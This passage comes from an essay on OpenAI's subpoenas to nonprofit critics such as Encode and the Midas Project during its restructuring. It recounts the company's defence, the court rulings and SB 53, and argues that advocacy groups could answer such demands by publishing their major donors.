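Johnston and the Midas Project also received 15-page subpoenas. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reports that these also covered every source of funding, with dates and amounts. Johnston said that if asked whether Musk funded him, he would happily have answered "man I wish". He objected because, as he described it, the subpoenas in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring.

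Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He added that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that deputies often deliver legal papers as a second job. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin disputes that, pointing to a letter in which he says the company tried to gut the bill.

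Kwon is partly right about negotiation, since a broad first request is normal in a lawsuit. But a group with three employees has to pay a lawyer to negotiate, which OpenAI can afford much more easily. A request for communications about a pending bill also goes well beyond what the company would need to find a hidden donor.

OpenAI got little of what it asked for. Encode objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin said the company never replied to the objection. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a magistrate judge ruled that further OpenAI requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company, and any role Meta had in it, would have to wait. Kwon later said the evidence-gathering period had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. His public defence cited no payment from Musk to either group.

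California's governor signed SB 53, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The subpoenas did some lasting damage to OpenAI's reputation among charities. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* includes them among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the company's new foundation.

A published list of major donors, with dates and shares, would have answered OpenAI's reasonable question before it asked and made the rest of its requests harder to justify as a search for hidden funders. The protection is limited, because an aggressive litigant could use the same list to decide whom to subpoena next. This is another reason to name only large donors, who can usually afford a lawyer.

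It also matters whether the person demanding disclosure accepts the same rule. A few months after O'Leary accused OpenAI's critics of dodging questions about their money, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was sending out emails that didn't mention OpenAI's funding. A group that receives a demand like the one sent to Encode could offer to name its major donors on the same day that the company making the demand lists every advocacy group it funds.
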